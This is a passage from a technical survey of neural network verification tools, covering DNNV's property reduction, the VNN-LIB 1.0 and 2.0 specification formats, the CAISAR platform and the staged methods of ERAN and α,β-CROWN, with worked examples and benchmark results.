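1. Negate the property. A counterexample is an input in the box for which y1 > y0 or y2 > y0.
2. Split at each "or". Case 1 looks for an input with y1 > y0, and case 2 looks for one with y2 > y0.
3. Write each case with "less than or equal". Case 1 says y0 − y1 < 0, which becomes y0 − y1 ≤ −δ, where −δ is the largest number below zero that the computer can represent.
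4. Add a ReLU neuron that is zero exactly when the case applies. For case 1 this is h = ReLU(y0 − y1 + δ).
5. Give the new network two outputs, s0 = h and s1 = 0, and ask the verifier to prove s0 > s1 throughout the box.

The proof fails only if h can be zero, which happens when class 1 beats class 0. Case 2 works the same way with y2 in place of y1. Two sets of scores show the effect, leaving out the tiny δ:

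| Scores (y0, y1, y2) | h in case 1 | h in case 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 2 | 4 | class 0 wins |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 | counterexample in case 1 |

The original property holds if the verifier proves both cases, and it is false if either case has a counterexample. If the verifier proves one case and times out on the other, the answer is "unknown".

Step 3 and the correctness proof in *DNNV* rely on there being a largest number below zero, which is true of floating-point numbers but not of real numbers. In single precision, δ is about 10⁻⁴⁵. A verifier that reasons about real numbers could in principle miss a counterexample with a margin smaller than δ, but other rounding errors are far larger.

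The same construction handles conditions other than robustness. One example in *DNNV* requires a clothing classifier to score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever it classifies an image as a coat. Negating this condition gives a single case in which ten inequalities must all hold. With ten classes, nine inequalities make "coat" the highest-scoring class, and the tenth puts "sneaker" above "pullover". DNNV adds one ReLU neuron for each inequality and sums their outputs, so s0 is zero only when all ten hold.

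This is harder for a verifier than the three-class query. The verifier must prove that, at every input in the box, at least one of the ten neurons is positive, but different neurons may be positive in different parts of the box. Interval bounds can prove this only if one particular neuron is positive throughout the box.

Reduction can also increase the number of verifier runs. For a network with k classes, a robustness property splits into k − 1 problems, so 200 classes produce 199 problems. If the back-end solves each one independently, it recomputes the bounds for the original layers every time.

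### Translation, execution and the verdict

DNNV writes each reduced problem in the back-end's own format, runs the back-end and converts its output. This took 437 lines of code for Planet, but only 89 for BaB and BaBSB because they reuse Planet's translator. The code for all 13 verifiers makes up about 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines.

DNNV returns "unsat", "sat", "unknown" or an error with its cause, and reports how long translation and verification took. When a back-end returns "sat", DNNV runs the network on the proposed counterexample and confirms that it breaks the property. The user can save the counterexample to a file and inspect it.

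This check guards only against a false "violated". When a back-end reports "holds", it gives no input to test, so DNNV passes on a false "holds" unchanged. The back-ends also share DNNV's simplification and reduction code, so a mistake there could affect several of them at once, as it could in PRODeep.

### What the evaluation measured

To measure how much translation helps, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer collected 19 benchmarks that developers had used to test the 13 verifiers. They checked which verifiers could run on which benchmarks, first directly and then through DNNV. Of the 247 possible pairs, they excluded 24 because the networks contain activation functions that the verifier cannot handle under any translation, which left 223.

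With DNNV, 166 of the 223 verifier-benchmark pairs worked, up from 68 without it. Planet worked on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1. If the excluded pairs are counted, the share that worked rises from 28% to 67%.

A few of the benchmarks show where translation works and where it stops:

| Benchmark | Properties | Networks | Support through DNNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify Drebin (Android malware) | 500 | 3 | all 13 verifiers |
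| Neurify DAVE (self-driving) | 200 | 1 | all except Reluplex and MIPVerify |
| DeepZono MNIST (digits) | 1,700 | 10 | no more than before |
| Collision Detection (vehicles) | 500 | 1 | none |

Reluplex fails on the DAVE benchmark because it doesn't support convolutions. MIPVerify also fails, because it accepts only boxes with the same ε in every direction, and some DAVE properties describe changes in brightness or contrast. To run the DeepZono benchmark, a verifier needs to support a residual network and some sigmoid and tanh networks.

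The Collision Detection benchmark is hard to convert to ONNX because its network applies max-pooling to a flat list of numbers, which has no direct equivalent in ONNX. Planet, BaB and BaBSB could already run the benchmark in their own format, so their users would lose it if they worked only through DNNV.

These figures count whole benchmarks, so a set of 7 properties has the same weight as one of 10,000. They also measure only whether a verifier can run. The evaluation doesn't report how many of the newly accessible instances the verifiers settled, or whether they ran more slowly on reduced problems than on problems in their native format. It is good evidence that incompatible formats had prevented comparisons, but it gives little evidence of how useful each new pairing of verifier and benchmark is.

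### DNNV's present state

DNNV supports few of today's leading verifiers. In July 2024, its README listed nine packages, which correspond to the same 13 verifiers as in 2021. DNNV requires Python 3.7, 3.8 or 3.9, and support for Python 3.9 ended in October 2025.

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools. DNNV supports only one of them, the sixth-placed nnenum, and has no translator for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV or SobolBox. A user could write one, since DNNV's design allows new back-ends, but would have to run it in an old Python environment or update DNNV first.

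Newer verifiers also need a translator less. Since 2021, VNN-COMP has supplied every network in ONNX and every property in VNN-LIB, so a tool that enters must read both formats. The competition's 2025 site recommends a VNN-LIB parser that Shriver wrote.

### The VNN-LIB file

VNN-LIB, the common format for properties, borrows its syntax from SMT solvers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give a short sample of version 1.0. In the same style, the three-class query looks like this:

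```
; inputs
(assert (and (<= 0.4 X0) (<= X0 0.6)))
(assert (and (<= 0.1 X1) (<= X1 0.3)))

; outputs
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2)))
```

Names that begin with X refer to the network's inputs, and names that begin with Y refer to its outputs. Each operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= Y0 Y1)` means y0 ≤ y1. The assertions must all be true at once.

The file describes a counterexample, which is an input in the box for which some rival class scores at least as high as class 0. If no such input exists, the verifier prints "unsat" and the network is robust. If a user instead wrote the desired behaviour, with y0 above both rivals, the verifier would misleadingly print "sat", which means "violated", when it found an input that the network puts in class 0.

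This query also treats ties slightly differently from the DNNV query. Because the last line uses `<=`, a tie between class 0 and a rival counts as a counterexample, whereas the reduction above lets class 0 win ties. Two tools could therefore give different results on such an input without either having a bug.

VNN-LIB keeps the "or" in a single query, which each verifier can split or leave whole. A verifier can therefore compute bounds for the hidden layers once and use them for every rival class. This reuse is difficult with DNNV because it produces separate problems.

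A VNN-LIB file is much less flexible than a DNNP program, because it contains only the final numbers. Someone has to choose the image, normalise it and work out the limits before writing the file. A 32 × 32 colour image needs limits for 3,072 inputs, and each new image or value of ε needs a new file. The traffic-sign benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe has 45 files, for three networks with three images each and five values of ε. But a verifier can read the problem without Python, the dataset or any preprocessing code.

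### Two ways around the format

VNN-LIB 1.0 describes one network with one input and one output. Competition files also keep the conditions on the inputs separate from the conditions on the outputs. Local robustness fits this pattern. When a property doesn't, users usually move part of it into the network.

LinearizeNN, a benchmark from Stony Brook University, does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that account for changes in the surroundings. Its proposers had approximated the network with a set of linear formulas, and wanted to verify that the true output f(x) stays close to each formula in the region where it applies:

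A·x + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

Both limits depend on x, so fixed limits on the output can't express the property. The proposers added a skip connection that carries the inputs past the other layers to the output, followed by a linear layer that combines the two. For example, suppose there is one input, the formula is 2x + 1 and the margin is 0.1 either way. The extended network can output

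d = f(x) − 2x − 1,

and the VNN-LIB file then only has to ask whether d can reach 0.1 or −0.1. The price is a more complicated network, which a verifier without support for skip connections cannot read.

In the second benchmark, ml4acopf, the network predicts how to run a power grid's generators for a given demand. The property requires that the prediction doesn't violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. These limits include the balance of power at each point, the capacity of the lines, and the permitted ranges for generator output and voltage. Computing the violations requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB doesn't have. The proposers, from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, therefore added a second part to the network that does the calculation.

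The first part, which is trained to make the prediction, contains only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, so almost any verifier could handle it on its own. The second part adds sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions, so tools that handle only ReLUs cannot verify the complete network. Of the seven ranked tools in 2025, six entered LinearizeNN but only four entered ml4acopf. The workaround may not be the only reason, since some ml4acopf networks are also large.

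Properties that compare two runs of a network, such as global robustness, need a similar workaround. In version 1.0, the user must merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then cannot share bounds between the copies and checks a different file from the one in use.

### What version 2.0 changes

Roy and colleagues identify three further problems with version 1.0. It has no formal grammar, so developers have written parsers for incompatible variants. It cannot specify the type of number a verifier should reason about. It also doesn't define precisely what a file means, so nobody can prove that a verifier or translator handles it correctly. One team wrote all of DNNV's translators, but each verifier's team writes its own VNN-LIB parser, so a vague standard leads to different readings of the same file.

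Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, after a request for comments in July on the vnn-list mailing list. A file now starts with the version number and a declaration of each network. After the version line, the three-class query becomes:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,3]))

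(assert (and (<= 0.4 X[0,0]) (<= X[0,0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (<= 0.1 X[0,1]) (<= X[0,1] 0.3)))
(assert (or (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])))
```

The declaration gives the shape and number type of each input and output. Its names don't have to match those in the ONNX file, because the verifier matches the declared inputs and outputs to the network's by order. A developer can therefore re-export the network with different internal names and keep the same property file.

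A file can declare several inputs and outputs, name values inside hidden layers, and refer to more than one network, so global robustness no longer requires a merged network. The user can mark two declarations of the same network as equal, which lets the verifier reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A separate mark is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network and its compressed version.

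The new grammar also lets an assertion combine inputs and outputs, so it can express the LinearizeNN property directly. With the formula 2x + 1 and a margin of 0.1, the counterexample is

```
(assert (or
  (>= Y[0,0] (+ (* 2.0 X[0,0]) 1.1))
  (<= Y[0,0] (+ (* 2.0 X[0,0]) 0.9))))
```

and the network needs no skip connection. The ml4acopf problem remains, because version 2.0 still has only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A user could now keep the violation formula in a second ONNX file and require its inputs to equal the first network's outputs. That would leave the trained network unchanged, but the verifier would still have to handle sines and cosines.

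Deployed networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but many verifiers treat them as functions on the real numbers and ignore rounding, which can make their verdicts unsound. VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses this with number types. Declaring `float32` means the property applies to the network as it runs. If the user declares `real` instead, the verifier may ignore rounding, and the file records that the user accepted this risk. Roy and colleagues chose this over excluding verifiers that ignore rounding from the standard. Declaring the type doesn't make any verifier more accurate, but a platform could use it to avoid combining verdicts about the floating-point network with verdicts about its real-valued version.

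The hardest part was defining what a VNN-LIB file means, because that depends on the ONNX network it refers to. ONNX has no formal definition and keeps changing. A working group has been preparing a formal definition for part of the format since 2024 but had not announced a release date as of 2026. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a network format must supply, including its number types, its arithmetic and the function that each output computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They checked the definitions in Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs.

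A proof about a particular network still needs someone to supply the ONNX part. Kaulen and colleagues give a practical example of this gap from the 2025 competition, where some tools returned counterexamples whose outputs were missing or did not match the results from ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX networks. The organisers ignored the stated outputs and reran the inputs themselves.

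### Adoption

To make the switch easier, Daggitt's team published parsers for C++, Python and Julia. He reports that they run 2 to 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing verifiers. Shared parsers should also reduce the number of incompatible variants, although a bug in one would affect every tool that uses it. Daggitt also planned to have students help developers upgrade in early 2026.

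A verifier can support only part of VNN-LIB 2.0, such as queries about a single network, because the standard includes a command that makes a verifier list its capabilities. The VNN-LIB project is building a searchable database from these lists. For each registered verifier, a script installs the tool, runs the command and stores the result. Users can then search for verifiers that support, for example, convolutions and polynomial arithmetic. A platform could use the same information to select its back-ends automatically, whereas DNNV's developers had to work out by hand which tools could run which benchmarks. Each tool reports its own capabilities, so the database doesn't guarantee that a listed feature works correctly.

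In May 2026 Roy and colleagues wrote that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to VNN-LIB 2.0, but they did not name any. They also expected VNN-COMP 2026, scheduled for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon, to include benchmarks in the new format. Adoption is unconfirmed, so users should check that a verifier accepts version 2.0 before converting their files. Existing benchmarks remain in version 1.0 unless someone converts them, so platforms will probably have to read both versions for some time. CAISAR, which has its own richer specification language, shields its users from this change by generating the input for each verifier.

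## CAISAR: specifying a property once and sending it to several provers

CAISAR separates the property from the verifier more completely than DNNV does. Users write properties in WhyML, a language already used to specify ordinary software, and CAISAR generates the VNN-LIB file or other input that each verifier needs. Unlike VNN-LIB 1.0, WhyML can also express properties that involve several networks.

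CAISAR stands for Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness, and its developers work at CEA List, a French research institute. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) introduced the platform in *CAISAR*, claiming that it "orchestrates and composes" verifiers. Orchestrating could simply mean sending the same problem to several tools, but composing suggests more, such as one tool using another's results, as Reluplex did with the bounds from symbolic propagation. CAISAR automates most of the translation, but the user still decides which tools to run, and the published experiments never use one tool's results in another.

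CAISAR extends Why3, a platform for proving that programs meet their specifications. Why3 turns a program and its specification into logical formulas, sends them to separate tools called provers, and collects the results. Why3 has no built-in support for neural networks, so CAISAR adds vectors, datasets and trained models to Why3's language, WhyML. CAISAR's documentation calls every back-end a "prover", including one that only runs tests.

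### A robustness query in WhyML

The three-class query from the previous section asked whether a network is robust around (0.5, 0.2) for ε = 0.1. CAISAR reads the input from a CSV file in which each row starts with the correct class, so here the file needs only the row `0,0.5,0.2`. Without the lines that import libraries, the query looks like this:

```
goal robustness:
  let nn = Model.read_model "net.onnx" in
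  let points = Dataset.read_dataset "points.csv" in
  let eps = (0.1:t) in
  CSV.forall_ points (fun label x ->
    forall v. has_length v (length x) ->
      let change = v - x in
      (forall i. 0 <= i < length change ->
         .- eps .<= change[i] .<= eps) ->
      forall j. 0 <= j <= 2 -> j <> label ->
        (nn @@ v)[label] .>= (nn @@ v)[j])
```

The expression `nn @@ v` stands for the network's scores on input v, and the operators with a dot work on floating-point numbers. The inner condition on `change` describes the box, and the last two lines require the correct class to score at least as high as every other class.

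This property compares the class of each nearby input with the class in the file, whereas the DNNV query compared it with the class that the network gives to x. If the network misclassifies x, this property is therefore false even for ε = 0.

### From the specification to the back-end

CAISAR and Why3 process the query in five steps.

1. **Read the files.** CAISAR converts the ONNX network to its own graph format, the Neural Intermediate Representation. It finds one row in the dataset, with class 0 and the values 0.5 and 0.2.
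2. **Expand the "for all" statements.** The statement about the dataset becomes one formula per row. Because `has_length` fixes the length of v at 2, CAISAR can replace v with two numbers, v0 and v1. The box becomes −0.1 ≤ v0 − 0.5 ≤ 0.1 and −0.1 ≤ v1 − 0.2 ≤ 0.1, and the condition on the rivals becomes y0 ≥ y1 and y0 ≥ y2.
3. **Rewrite the goal for the back-end.** Why3 can split a goal with several conclusions into separate ones. For Marabou, which searches for counterexamples, CAISAR also negates the property, so the query asks for a point in the box where y1 > y0 or y2 > y0.
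4. **Print the result.** nnenum and α,β-CROWN receive a VNN-LIB file with the ONNX network. A general SMT solver can't read ONNX, so CAISAR writes the network's arithmetic into the formula as well.
5. **Run the back-end.** Why3 starts the program and collects its answer, which CAISAR prints as "Valid" for holds or "Invalid" for violated.

The second step works only if CAISAR can determine the length of every vector. It also can't handle formulas that alternate "for all" and "there exists", because the back-ends' input formats have no quantifiers.

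A manual page, CAISAR's *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset*, runs a similar specification on 100 digit images with this command:

```
caisar verify --prover nnenum -L examples/mnist/ --format whyml examples/mnist/property.why
```

The answer is "Invalid" for the whole set, and CAISAR doesn't report which image caused it. One misclassified image would be enough, since the specification uses the correct labels. To get a verdict for each image, a user can put each one in its own file. A user can also easily misread the result, because the text describes a 1% perturbation but the code sets ε to 0.375, more than a third of the full brightness range.

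### The back-ends

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, list nine back-ends:

| Back-end | What it does |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | verify neural networks |
| Marabou | verifies networks with a modified simplex method that postpones case splits |
| PyRAT | encloses the outputs a network can produce |
| SAVer | verifies support vector machines, an older kind of classifier |
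| AIMOS | tests a model on transformed inputs |
| CVC5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | solve general logical formulas |

CAISAR also accepts gradient-boosted trees from the XGBoost library, but processes them separately. When CAISAR's developers released version 0.2 in 2023, they estimated that adding a verifier that reads VNN-LIB would require editing only two small files.

The same institute has developed PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, since 2019, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024). Like AI2, PyRAT computes its bounds with abstract domains. Girard-Satabin and colleagues list the main ones as intervals with symbolic formulas, zonotopes, and the linear bounds of DeepPoly. If a network has few inputs, PyRAT can also tighten the bounds by splitting the input box into pieces.

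How much a cut helps depends on which input it divides. In the two-neuron network from the first section, both inputs have a range of width 2, so a rule that always cuts the widest range doesn't distinguish between them. The linear bound on class B's score was x1 + 2, which doesn't contain x2. Cutting x1 at zero gives bounds of 4/3 and 8/3, which settles one half immediately for c = 2.5, while cutting x2 at zero gives 8/3 on both halves and settles neither. PyRAT's rules for zonotopes and DeepPoly score each input by its estimated influence on the outputs, and a score based on this linear bound would be higher for x1.

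AIMOS does metamorphic testing, which transforms an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the output matches the prediction. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried this on the 45 aircraft networks by mirroring one input, which should mirror the network's advice. The networks gave the expected answer 89.7% of the time when the original advice was "clear of conflict", and 95.3% to 99.8% of the time for the four turning instructions. AIMOS can find violations without a full verification run, but passing its tests doesn't prove that a property holds.

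### Registering another configuration

A back-end can behave very differently under different settings, such as PyRAT's choice of domains. CAISAR detects the back-ends on the user's computer and supplies a default configuration for each. Users can add a configuration by naming it in the file `caisar-detection-data.conf` and listing the command-line options to pass to the back-end. They can then select it by name with `--prover-altern`. A PyRAT user could, for example, run the same specification with a fast configuration and a more precise one.

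CAISAR 5.0, released on 19 December 2025, added an option called `prover-precision` that adjusts the balance between speed and precision for every supported back-end, according to the changelog in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025). Users still have to decide how much precision to ask for, but they no longer have to learn each tool's own options for setting it.

### Moving part of a property into the network

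CAISAR's main addition to earlier platforms is a way to verify properties that ordinary verifiers can't read. Alberti and colleagues give the example of two networks whose outputs should differ by at most 0.125 on every valid input. This is useful when a developer compresses a network and wants to know how much its behaviour has changed. With the networks renamed, the property is:

```
goal compression:
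  let full = Model.read_model "full.onnx" in
  let small = Model.read_model "small.onnx" in
  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 5 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < Vector.length x ->
       0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
    let a = full @@ x in
    let b = small @@ x in
    .- delta .<= a[0] .- b[0] .<= delta
```

Since VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express this, CAISAR builds a larger network that contains both originals and does the subtraction itself:

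```
               ┌── full ─── first output ──┐
x (5 numbers) ─┤                           ├── subtract ── d
               └── small ── first output ──┘
```

The remaining property fits the standard form: if all five inputs lie between 0 and 1, d must lie between −0.125 and 0.125. Any verifier that supports the operations in the new network can try to prove it.

To build such a network, CAISAR searches the formula for terms that VNN-LIB doesn't support, starting from the outermost. If a term corresponds to ONNX operations, CAISAR adds them to the graph, removes the term from the formula, and puts a reference to the new output in its place. This also works when one network's output feeds another, as in a second example from Alberti and colleagues:

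nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0.

The new network takes x0, x1 and ε as inputs. It contains two copies of nn1, one for x0 and one for x1, and also computes x1 + ε. A Concat operation joins that sum to the output of the second copy, and nn2 takes the pair as input. A final addition produces the network's output, and the verifier only has to check that this output is positive.

Similar work was done by hand for the LinearizeNN and ml4acopf benchmarks. CAISAR does it automatically, but only for a limited set of formulas. Its developers described the method as working "within particular patterns" when they released version 2.0 in June 2024. It handles simple arithmetic but not conditions such as "if the first score is positive, then...". ONNX has an operation for these conditions, but few verifiers support it. The new network also processes its inputs one number at a time, whereas verifiers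 are fastest on large arrays.

### What happened when verifiers received these networks

Alberti and colleagues first tested the method on ten properties of the aircraft networks. These networks take normalised inputs, so the usual benchmark files contain normalised limits that an aviation expert would not recognise. The first property requires the score for "clear of conflict" not to exceed 1,500 if the other aircraft is distant and slow. The real score is 373.95 times the network's raw output plus 7.519, so a conventional property file has to state the limit as about 3.991. In CAISAR, the user writes 1,500 and defines the normalisation in WhyML, and the tool moves the conversion into the network.

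They ran each property in its normalised form and again with the conversion inside the network. They list Marabou separately from maraboupy, its Python interface, because the two support different operations. The table gives the number of properties, out of ten, on which each tool returned "holds" or "violated".

| Tool | Normalised | Conversion inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7, with 3 crashes |
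| maraboupy | 8 | 4, all contradicted by nnenum |
| Marabou | 7 | 0, because it doesn't support Concat |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2, with 8 timeouts |

nnenum coped best, and its crashes came from a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files. PyRAT never reversed a verdict, but the more complicated network cost it four of its six results. For example, it proved the fourth property in 25 seconds in the normalised form and timed out after about four minutes on the other version.

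The maraboupy results are more worrying because they contradict those of other provers. With the conversion inside the network, maraboupy reported counterexamples to four properties that nnenum proved. It also reported a counterexample to the normalised version of the tenth property, which Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all proved. Numerical precision may have contributed to that error, since CAISAR wrote the specification in double precision while the aircraft networks use single precision. Alberti and colleagues also found an inconsistency between Marabou and maraboupy and reported it to the developers.

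Running several tools on one specification exposed an error that a user of maraboupy alone could have missed. But a platform that accepted the first conclusive verdict would have made the same error, because on the ninth property maraboupy reported its false counterexample after 5 seconds and nnenum finished its proof after 9. Running the original network on the proposed counterexample, as DNNV does, should catch such errors. Alberti and colleagues don't describe such a check in CAISAR.

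The second case study used a support vector machine that classifies handwritten digits. It compares the ten classes in pairs, gives the winner of each pair a vote, and outputs the class with the most votes. CAISAR rewrites these steps as network operations so that a neural network verifier can analyse the model. Alberti and colleagues ran PyRAT through CAISAR on ten images and compared it with the specialised tool SAVer. The two tools agreed on every image, proving robustness for eight and finding violations for two. SAVer took 35 to 53 milliseconds per image, while PyRAT took 19 to 22 seconds, several hundred times as long. The agreement is some evidence that the translation is correct, although ten images is a small sample. SAVer is the better choice for plain robustness, but it can't check anything else, and its developers no longer seem to be working on it.

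The third case study tested two properties, each involving two networks, with less success. In the first, one network receives a dataset input changed by up to 0.01 and passes its output to a second network, which must pick the class that the dataset gives for that input. With a one-hour limit, nnenum and PyRAT timed out and maraboupy returned "Invalid". Alberti and colleagues think maraboupy probably found a counterexample, but it gave false counterexamples on the aircraft networks, so its verdict alone is weak evidence that the property fails. Every back-end timed out on the other property, which limits the difference between two networks to 0.125.

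CAISAR can therefore express these properties and send them to existing verifiers, but the experiments include no proof of a property over two networks. One likely reason is the size of the task, since the 0.125 property covers every valid input rather than a small box around one, and the verifier has to bound two networks at once.

### Global robustness

The changelog for version 5.0 also lists support for global robustness, which covers the whole input domain. The simplest definition requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to receive the same class. Almost no useful classifier can satisfy this, because a network that uses two classes on a connected set of inputs has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close.

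A more useful definition applies only where the network is confident. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and gives class A the score x and class B the score −x. The inputs 0.01 and −0.01 receive different classes, so the simple definition fails for any ε of 0.02 or more, and inputs even closer to zero break it for smaller values. The softmax function converts the two scores to confidences that add up to 1, and A's confidence is

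1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

This reaches 60% at x ≈ 0.203. By symmetry, B's confidence reaches 60% at x ≈ −0.203. An input with at least 60% confidence is therefore at least 0.203 away from the other class. If the property covers only pairs where at least one input reaches that confidence, it holds for ε = 0.2 and fails for ε = 0.25.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* presents a method for checking such properties using self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side so that a verifier can compare two inputs. Softmax contains exponentials, so the method replaces it with an approximation that Marabou can handle. Alberti and colleagues named confidence-based properties as a priority for CAISAR shortly before version 5.0 came out.

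CAISAR's method of merging networks suits this task because it can put two copies of the same network into one file. But the verifier can't share bounds between the copies, so Roy and colleagues' objection to merged networks applies here too. The changelog gives no timings and refers users to the manual for examples. The timeouts on two-network properties suggest that proofs on large networks may be slow. The developers have since released version 6.0, which is available through OCaml's *package caisar*.

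### How much CAISAR orchestrates and composes

CAISAR automates the steps between the specification and the verdict, including building a merged network, so the user can switch provers without rewriting the property.

The user must still install the back-ends, name one on the command line, and choose its configuration and time limit. This requires some knowledge of the tools, such as that Marabou rejects merged networks and that AIMOS only runs tests. When two back-ends return conflicting results, as they did on the aircraft networks, the user must also work out which one is right.

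Girard-Satabin and colleagues described two kinds of composition in 2022. In the first, CAISAR runs several solvers on the same task and summarises which succeeded and which failed. They considered this an important difference from DNNV, but a DNNV user could produce a similar summary with a short script that runs each verifier. The second kind verifies a pipeline in which one model's output feeds another, so it combines models rather than verifiers. Support for pipelines of neural networks came later. CAISAR's developers explained in the 2024 announcement of version 2.0 that users could already write specifications with several networks, but CAISAR had been unable to translate them into queries.

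In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues planned for CAISAR to call a tool like PyRAT repeatedly with tighter bounds until the answer was precise enough, and to use metamorphic transformations to divide the input space for a verifier. They also wanted it to learn from past problems which tool to try on a new one. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues were still developing rules for that choice. Under these rules, CAISAR would suggest starting with the back-end and configuration that had worked best on similar networks and properties.

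## ERAN, α,β-CROWN and NNV: running cheap and exact methods in stages

In CAISAR, the user decides which back-end to try first. ERAN, α,β-CROWN and NNV each combine several methods in one tool and run the slower ones only on what the faster ones leave undecided.

Suppose the fast method takes t seconds per instance and settles a fraction p of the instances, while the slow method takes T seconds. Running the fast one first takes t + (1 − p)·T seconds on average, which saves time when

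t < p·T.

With t = 1, T = 100 and p = 0.6, the average falls from 100 seconds to 41. If the fast method settles nothing, the average rises to 101. The time saved is often less than the formula predicts, because a fast method tends to settle instances that the slow one would also have finished quickly. But even when the fast method is inconclusive, the slow one can reuse its bounds, as Reluplex did in the PRODeep experiments.

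### ERAN: bounds first, then solvers

Researchers in Zurich developed ERAN in a series of papers from 2018 to 2022. The documentation, ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, lists five main analyses, which the user selects with the `--domain` option:

| Domain | Method |
|---|---|
| `deepzono` | DeepZ, which uses zonotopes |
| `deeppoly` | DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds and intervals |
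| `gpupoly` | DeepPoly on a graphics processor |
| `refinezono` | DeepZ, then linear programming and MILP |
| `refinepoly` | DeepPoly, then the same solvers and joint bounds on groups of neurons |

In its two "refine" domains, ERAN first computes bounds for the network, then uses a solver to tighten them. By default, each linear or MILP problem has a time limit of one second. The solver can do more in that second on a faster computer, so the same command can prove more there.

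Joint bounds can prove properties that separate bounds on each neuron cannot. In the two-neuron network from the first section, separate lines for h1 and h2 gave a limit of 3, which is too loose for c = 2.5. The joint bound h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 also holds everywhere in the box. When both neurons are on, the sum is 2·x1, which is at most x1 + 1 because x1 is at most 1, and the other cases are similar. This bound lowers the limit to 2, which proves the property without splitting a neuron. ERAN's method for finding such inequalities, PRIMA, considers small groups of neurons because the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

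ERAN's recommended settings depend on how much time the user has. The option `--complete True` passes the bounds to a full MILP encoding, which can settle any instance on a ReLU network given enough time. For a more precise but still incomplete analysis of a fully connected network, ETH Zurich suggests refining individual neurons with limits of 10 seconds. For a convolutional network, it suggests encoding only the last one or two layers exactly, with at most 100 neurons and a limit of 250 seconds. ERAN first tries to prove robustness, and searches for an adversarial example if it cannot.

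Published results show when a more precise stage is worth the extra time. On a digit classifier with 48,064 neurons, trained for robustness, DeepZ and DeepPoly both proved 97% of the images robust at ε = 0.1, but DeepZ took 5 seconds on average and DeepPoly 50. At ε = 0.3, DeepZ proved 37% in 17 seconds and DeepPoly 43% in 88 seconds. PRIMA took longer on some much smaller networks that were not trained for robustness. On one with 510 neurons, it took 159 seconds per image and proved 510 of the 960 correctly classified images robust at ε = 0.026, where at most 842 of the 960 could have been robust.

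ERAN's later stages also give a weaker guarantee, because the tool accounts for floating-point rounding in its own bounds but not in the linear and MILP solvers that the "refine" domains use.

Later verifiers proved more properties than ERAN. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report results on a benchmark of residual networks for CIFAR-10 images, listing 43 proofs for ERAN in the 2021 competition and 60 for β-CROWN on their own hardware.

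### The stages of α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. By default it starts with a gradient attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. According to the reference page MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the default is 100 steps from each of 64 random starting points. Several starts reduce the risk of getting stuck on a flat region, as the attack from (−0.5, 0) did in the first section.

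If the attack fails, α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds. CROWN does this in one pass with a fixed line below each uncertain ReLU. But any line h ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron. Suppose z lies in [−2, 2] and the next layer computes z/2 − h. The lower line gives

z/2 − h ≤ (1/2 − α)·z.

The bound is 1 when α is 0 or 1, but it is exactly 0 when α is 1/2. α-CROWN starts with initial slopes and improves them by gradient steps, 100 by default, which takes more time and memory.

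In a MathWorks example with branch and bound turned off, these early stages determined whether the network was robust for 17 of 20 digit images at ε = 0.01. An attack from 100 starting points found counterexamples for 13 images, and plain CROWN proved four robust.

Branch and bound works on what is left. α,β-CROWN usually splits uncertain neurons and bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor. The β part makes the bounds take each split into account. Suppose a split turns h1 off, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the verifier needs an upper limit on x1 + 2·x2. Over the whole box, the limit is 3. Since x1 + x2 is never positive in this case, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0 cannot make the expression smaller:

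x1 + 2·x2 ≤ (1 − β)·x1 + (2 − β)·x2.

With β = 1 the right-hand side is x2, so the limit falls to 1. The verifier tunes β and α together, using 50 gradient steps by default.

α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes. These are inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some points that the relaxation allows, such as h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 in the ERAN example. One component, GCP-CROWN, brings general cuts into bound propagation, including cuts from a MILP solver. Another, BICCOS, derives cuts from conflicts found during branch and bound.

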